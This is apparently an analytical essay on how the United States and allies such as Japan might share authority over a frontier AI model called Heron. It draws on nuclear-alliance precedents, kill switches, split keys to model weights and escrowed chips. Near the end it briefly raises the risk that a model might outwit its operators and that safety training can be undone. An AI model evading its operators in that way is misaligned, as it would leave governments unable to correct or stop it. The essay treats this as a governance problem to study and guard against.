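The shared locks for AI are still only designs, although the mathematics of secret sharing is well established and manufacturers already sell security chips and tamper-resistant cases. Aarne and Petrie called theirs "a proposed technology" in April 2025. They warned that commercial security chips would often be too weak for agreements between states, partly because manufacturers rush new products to market.

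The international project that would split its weights and give founders kill switches does not exist either, and Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments still had to build a broader "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict advanced AI. The witness said governments also lacked the political will to use it.

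### Control of the building

The country that hosts a data centre controls its doors, electricity and staff. If Heron ran in Virginia, American officials could disconnect a Japanese kill switch from the network or spend months trying to open the sealed chips. Allies could not easily keep American security agencies away, because they would need those agencies to protect the model from other countries. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report which found that stopping determined states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help.

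Allied inspectors could live on site, as American officers did at the Thor bases, and report any attempt to break the locks. The chips could also erase their keys if someone opened the case. The Americans would then have the machines but no readable copy of Heron, unless they had saved one earlier.

These safeguards make it easier to share the power to stop a system than the power to start one. Japan could stop Heron just by withholding something the system needed, such as a key or a licence. To start it over American objections, Japan would need the weights, a way to decrypt them, enough chips and people able to run the system, all outside American control. Similarly, Britain could block a Thor launch by refusing to turn its key, but it had no warhead of its own to put on the missile.

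Washington could keep an unlocked copy of the model elsewhere, so Japan would also need inspections beyond the building that held its lock. Even those inspections could miss a copy on a few storage drives.

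## What the arrangements have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten arrangements with the June 2026 order, which gave allies no rights. The fifth column shows who physically held the weapon, base, satellite or model.

| Case | Right | Decision covered | Trigger | Who held it | What the weaker party gave | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | Consent | Use of the atomic bomb | Any use against a third country | United States | Scientists and commercial claims | Britain approved the bombing of Japan, then gave up the right |
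| American bases in Britain, since 1951 | Consent | Missions from the bases | An "emergency", as circumstances allow | US aircraft, British airfields | Airfields and a risk of retaliation | Britain limited missions against Iran in 2026 |
| Thor missiles, 1958–63 | Joint authorisation | Launch from Britain | Every launch | British missiles, US warheads | Sites and crews | No launch; Britain retired them when US support was due to end |
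| American bases in Japan, since 1960 | Consultation, with an assurance close to consent | Deployments, equipment, combat missions | Three listed cases | US forces on Japanese land | Bases | No known formal request |
| NATO, since 1962 | Consultation | Nuclear plans and use | Possible use, if time permits | Mostly the United States | Bases, aircraft and pilots | Allies shaped the guidelines; no nuclear use |
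| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Weighted vote | Satellites, budgets, prices | Fourteen listed kinds of decision | Members jointly, with an American manager | Money and ground stations | The US accepted a smaller vote in 1973 |
| Space station, since 1998 | Consensus, but the American chair can decide | Operation and use | No agreement in time | Each partner, for its own parts | Modules and equipment | Russia flew a tourist despite NASA's objections |
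| South Korea, since 2023 | Consultation | Nuclear plans and use in Korea | Possible use, with "every effort" to consult | United States | A renewed promise not to build a bomb | The talks survived new governments; no crisis yet |
| British AI testing, since 2023 | None, only access by permission | Release of new models | A company offers a model | American companies | Test results | The White House interrupted it in September 2026 |
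| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | The EU's own legal power | Sale in the EU | A breach or serious risk | Mostly American companies | Nothing | No withdrawal order by early December |
| American order of June 2026 | None | Suspension of two models | A letter from the commerce secretary | An American company | Nothing | Allies lost access without notice |

These cases differ in too many ways to prove much, but negotiators will probably draw on them anyway. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that governments may have more confidence in a condition that worked in an earlier agreement, so negotiators could carry a mistaken lesson into the next one.

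### Rights over plans

A right to help write plans seems to last longer than a right over a single decision. Britain's veto over use of the atomic bomb lasted less than five years, while NATO's Nuclear Planning Group has met since 1967. Planning rights probably last because they constrain the leader less. A president who discusses targets with allies can still ignore their views later, so he has little reason to end the discussions.

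The American bases in Britain are a clear exception, because Britain's right to refuse a mission applies to single decisions and has lasted 75 years. NATO only partly fits the pattern, because its planning group outlasted the Cold War but its standing nuclear plans did not. A committee's age isn't evidence of its influence, since a right that never inconveniences the leader can last indefinitely.

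Planning still suits AI for a different reason. *The rival AI deployment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an agreement that states would reach before deployment on the safety tests a system must pass and the uses they rule out. Even if the agreement lasted only a few years, it could cover dozens of releases, while an ally that relied on vetoes would have to win the same argument for each one.

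### Information and votes

Two British cases suggest that information matters more than a formal vote, much as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. In 1945 Britain had a veto over the atomic bomb, but most of its ministers knew nothing about the weapon. In 2025 British testers helped persuade Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, although they had no legal right to see the company's models.

Information is less useful if it never reaches anyone with the power to refuse. Sir John Anderson knew more about the bomb than almost anyone else in Churchill's government, but Churchill would not let him tell the War Cabinet. NASA understood the risks of the 2001 tourist flight and could overrule its partners, but Russia flew the tourist on its own rocket. Votes can also restrain a well-informed leader. Comsat knew more about Intelsat's satellites than the other members did, but still needed some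 of their votes for important decisions.

Sharing information can also harm the side that gives it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because it required close technical work in which each side risked exposing its secrets. The same problem would arise with Japanese testing of Heron. A short summary of test results would reveal few of the developer's methods, but the Japanese would learn little from it. If they had enough access to judge Heron for themselves, they might also learn how to copy parts of it.

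### Territory, keys and secret promises

Rights backed by territory or equipment have mostly outlived leaders' private promises. But governments also made most of those rights public, so it is hard to tell whether the physical backing or the publicity mattered more. The understanding on British bases was backed by airfields, and Truman and Churchill published its terms. Roosevelt's promises to Churchill were secret, and they collapsed even though Britain held uranium that the United States badly needed.

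South Korea's public agreement with the United States also remained in place after both presidents who made it had left office, although South Korea holds no American nuclear weapons and no key to any. The country's capacity to build a bomb may have helped the agreement last.

Physical control did not always preserve a government's say over the use of a weapon. The British key to the Thor missiles became useless after about five years because Britain would not maintain the missiles without American support. But some secret understandings, such as the one on nuclear-armed ships in Japanese ports, lasted for decades because both governments wanted to avoid the subject. American officials had no similar reason to keep Britain's secret veto over the bomb, which only restricted them.

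An ally would therefore do best to obtain its right publicly and tie it to something the leader will still need in ten years. A share in a data centre full of ageing chips might lose its value as quickly as the Thor key did.

### Exceptions for emergencies

Consultation agreements usually make an exception for emergencies, and the wording of that exception can determine whether an ally hears anything before the leader acts. NATO's Athens guidelines promised the least consultation after a nuclear attack, when the allies would have the most at stake. On the space station, the American chair can decide once time runs out, but the partners never defined how long they should have.

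The exception for urgent cases mattered less when the leading government had time to ask. The United States asked Britain before the missions against Libya and Iran, even though their agreement had a broad escape clause. Japan's right to be consulted was weakened more often by narrow definitions than by urgency.

Developers plan most AI releases in advance, so governments would usually have time to talk. An emergency exception would matter most when the leading government wanted to withdraw a model, and that government would decide whether there was an emergency. The June 2026 letter cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Washington could cite the same risk for almost any powerful model at any time.

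Allies could ask for an exception that expires. Washington could act immediately, but it would have to consult them within, say, three days to keep the measure in force.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of this evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which are used very differently from AI. A nuclear strike is a rare, single act that a head of government orders through a military chain of command. Companies deploy AI continuously, mostly for paying customers, and often use a model internally before outsiders know it exists. An ally could prevent a whole nuclear attack with one veto, but vetoing the release of Heron would stop only one version of a product that the developer might replace within months.

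AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails because AI has so many ordinary uses and governments cannot control its ingredients as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly taken advanced chips to China on a large scale, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs. The article adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas a model's value rises gradually with its performance. It argues that institutions such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for technology that many countries already have, are a better guide. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) also rejects the comparison.

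In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI systems are often identical, so inspectors checking one would see the secrets of the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems distinguishable, perhaps by running them on different hardware. This could also help an ally whose consent is needed for military use. If military copies of Heron ran on special chips, Japan could tell more easily which jobs needed its consent.

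Most of these objections concern attempts to stop AI from spreading. They are weaker against sharing decisions about a model the leading government already controls. But the point about gradual value also applies to vetoing a release. If Japan kept Heron off the market, customers could buy a slightly weaker model from someone else, so the veto would delay an improvement but not keep the capability out of use.

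Important thresholds are also harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons. After the first Soviet atomic test, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, and some senior Americans still did not want to believe the result. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that rivals will probably have no comparable way to detect the first superintelligent system. Even Forethought's draft treaty for an allied project relies on a committee of experts to decide, if necessary, when the project has achieved AGI. That date starts the countdown to talks on permanent terms, so the committee's membership matters to any ally hoping for more votes.

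The Modern War Institute notes that nuclear security is mainly about controlling people, while AI safety involves controlling a system that might outwit its operators. Requiring two keys can stop an officer from launching a missile alone, but it can't stop a model from misbehaving after both governments have approved its release.

In a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful for limited purposes, even where the technologies differ. Nuclear strategy gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry between states, and they can learn from past failures what to avoid. One such failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might view a project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes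 similarly.

The nuclear cases are most useful for studying how allies behave when they depend on a stronger state and have little time. Intelsat is a closer comparison for commercial releases because its members sold a service and had to set prices. Conventional bombing missions from British bases may be the best guide to military AI because they happen more often than nuclear strikes, so Britain can learn from one request before it answers the next.

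### A leader that no longer needs its partners

All the rights in the table were easier to keep because breaking them would have harmed the leader. Advanced AI could change this. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that it might give the leading state new weapons, enormous wealth and even protection from nuclear attack, so that the state could break nearly any commitment with little harm to itself. Other governments might refuse a deal merely because they believed this would happen.

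*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains that countries usually punish a state that breaks a treaty by reducing trade and military cooperation with it. A state whose economy had outgrown everyone else's would have much less to fear from this. In a made-up example, Washington would gain 10 by breaking a promise and lose 30 in trade, chips and trust, so it keeps the promise. After a breakthrough in AI, it would gain 100 and lose only 5, so it has good reason to break the promise.

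Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the "power shift" problem. They consider how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They also describe a "type shift" problem, where a government's intentions can change. An election may bring in a more aggressive president, or the sitting president may become more aggressive once domination looks possible.

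The United States could not prove its good intentions just by making a large sacrifice. Suppose a rival is considering a preventive attack that would do 20 units of damage to the United States. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the attack. A government that secretly planned to exploit its advantage for a gain of 100 would give up as much as 120, because it would also be protecting that gain. The aggressive government could therefore match any sacrifice the restrained one was willing to make, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

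Allies such as Japan would worry more about losing their say over Heron than about an American attack. Losing that say would be a smaller betrayal, but this makes the promise to Japan harder to rely on, because a government that would never attack an ally might still ignore its vote.

In the RAND collection, James Fearon gives reasons to doubt that any country will gain such an advantage. He argues that AI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because nobody could fully test a surprise attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and the enemy could use decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, the United States could never safely invade a nuclear-armed country. This would protect Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons, more directly than Japan or the Netherlands. But even Britain would not threaten nuclear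 war over the release of a model.

Patell and Guest point out that a promise may not have to last forever. If other countries expect to catch up in five years, they need it to hold for only about that long. They may also accept a weaker guarantee if they are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that Washington would abuse it.

### Starting early, with steps each side can reverse

Governments could start building trust while the American lead is still small enough for partners to retaliate. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests phased agreements in which each side starts with small, reversible steps. China, for example, might pause some of its most advanced AI work without dismantling its programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal.

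An ally such as Japan could similarly pay for a data centre in instalments while the United States gave it first notice of releases, then a right to be consulted, and later a veto over releasing model weights. If the United States missed a step, Japan would withhold the next instalment. Officials in both countries would also practise making decisions together before a crisis.

But an aggressive government could keep all its early promises and wait. The steps also become harder to reverse over time. A Chinese programme that stopped for two years could restart, but it would be two years further behind. Early cooperation gives partners evidence about how Washington behaves while it needs them, but they would still have to guess how it would behave afterwards.

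### Putting computers in other countries

Forethought's plan would place half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States. Patell and Guest describe a related idea, escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that its owner loses by breaking a promise. Money is a poor choice because Washington could break its promise after getting the money back. AI chips might work better because American companies could use chips in another country remotely for as long as they liked, and the host country could seize or destroy them if Washington broke the agreement.

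The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a country that advanced AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the American economy grows, or depositing something AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

Splitting all American and allied computing equally between the United States and its allies would require moving a large share of American capacity abroad. The United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how well groups of AI chips work together, in May 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. China had 15%, which left 10% for everyone else. Even if all those other countries were allies, the United States would have to move about 43% of its capacity to reach an equal split. A new project could spread its own data centres more easily, but the United States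 would still have most of the other computers.

A state with advanced AI might also try to take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so Washington would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. The threat of this might deter a war, but it would do less to protect a vote, because destroying billions of dollars' worth of chips would be an extreme response to one release of Heron.

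### Keeping each other dependent

Washington might also keep its promises because it still needed its allies' chipmaking machines, researchers and customers. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, so that Washington couldn't play them off against one another. The coalition could, for example, threaten to ban its members' citizens from working on American AI projects.

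These threats affect new chips more than those already running, and the United States might use its existing chips to finish an AI system that made Dutch machines less important. AI Frontiers also expects the current concentration of chipmaking expertise to be temporary.

The allies depend heavily on the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and says no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching that. A complete break would therefore hurt the allies quickly, while much of the damage to the United States would come later. Mutual dependence gives both sides a good reason to avoid a quarrel, but the allies would need some other protection once Washington needed them less.

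### Limits inside the United States

Domestic law could make breaking a promise more politically damaging even when foreign governments had lost their leverage. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force abroad, so that a president who ignored Congress would face opposition at home. The law would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by Heron might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and finish within an hour.

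Covert action presents a similar problem. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances can notify only eight congressional leaders. Other members of Congress might then know no more about an operation than Japan did.

Developers could also train American models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest consider this a useful signal but a weak guarantee, because training does not reliably control a model's behaviour and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo some of it. Rules built into chips could be harder to evade. Aarne and Petrie argue that such rules may be needed if a state could gain a decisive advantage by cheating briefly, because inspectors would discover the breach too late.

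None of these measures would reliably restrain a government that already had an overwhelming advantage. Allies who fear such an advantage should therefore seek influence over the decisions that might produce it, especially decisions about using AI inside a company to build more capable AI.

### An illustration: dividing the rights over Heron

The table below only illustrates how two governments might divide the decisions about one model. Washington wants Japan's money and technical help but intends to keep primary authority.

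| Decision | Japan's right | What Washington can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Notice within a week, followed by monthly reports on test results and major uses | Allow the work to continue |
| Release to selected partners | Two weeks' consultation, and a right to nominate Japanese organisations | Choose the final list |
| Public release | A month's consultation and early testing, with a veto over releasing the weights | Approve access through the company's servers |
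| Military use | A share in writing the rules, with a veto over operations through Japanese networks or data centres | Order other operations within the rules, and decide on uses they don't cover |
| Emergency withdrawal | Immediate notice, then consultation within three days | Suspend the model at once |

Giving Japan notice suits internal use because the company's staff would use Heron constantly, and a veto over each task would halt their work. Japan should learn from the reports when Heron starts helping to design its successor. If Japan learned this only when the successor was ready, it would have missed the period when its technical advice could have been most useful.

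For the release to selected partners, Japan mainly needs Washington to consider its power companies and hospitals before settling the list. Consultation gives Japan two weeks to argue for including them. Japanese testers could use that time to look for weaknesses, so that the company could fix them before more people had access.

Consultation also suits a public release through the company's servers, because Washington can restrict access later if something goes wrong. A release of the weights can't be undone, so Japan has a stronger case for a veto over it. The veto would constrain Washington relatively little, since the company could keep selling access to Heron while the governments argued. With several allies in the agreement, a weighted vote could replace Japan's veto and prevent one country from blocking the release alone. The governments could also back either arrangement with a split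 key to the weights.

Washington would almost certainly refuse to give Japan a veto over all military use of AI. A veto limited to Japanese networks and data centres would cover the operations most likely to bring retaliation against Japan, and Japan would have some physical ways to enforce it. For operations elsewhere, Japan would have to rely on the agreed rules and records showing whether American forces had followed them.

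In an emergency, the US government needs to be able to stop Heron without waiting for Japan's government. The two governments should consult on how and when to restore the model, with a presumption that Japanese and American organisations get it back on the same terms. If the US government wanted to restore the model for Americans first, it would have to explain why to Japan's government.

Washington would also decide anything not on the list, such as whether to lease Heron to another government. Japan would need to review the list with Washington at least once a year, and before each major new version of the model, to add uses that nobody had thought of when they signed.
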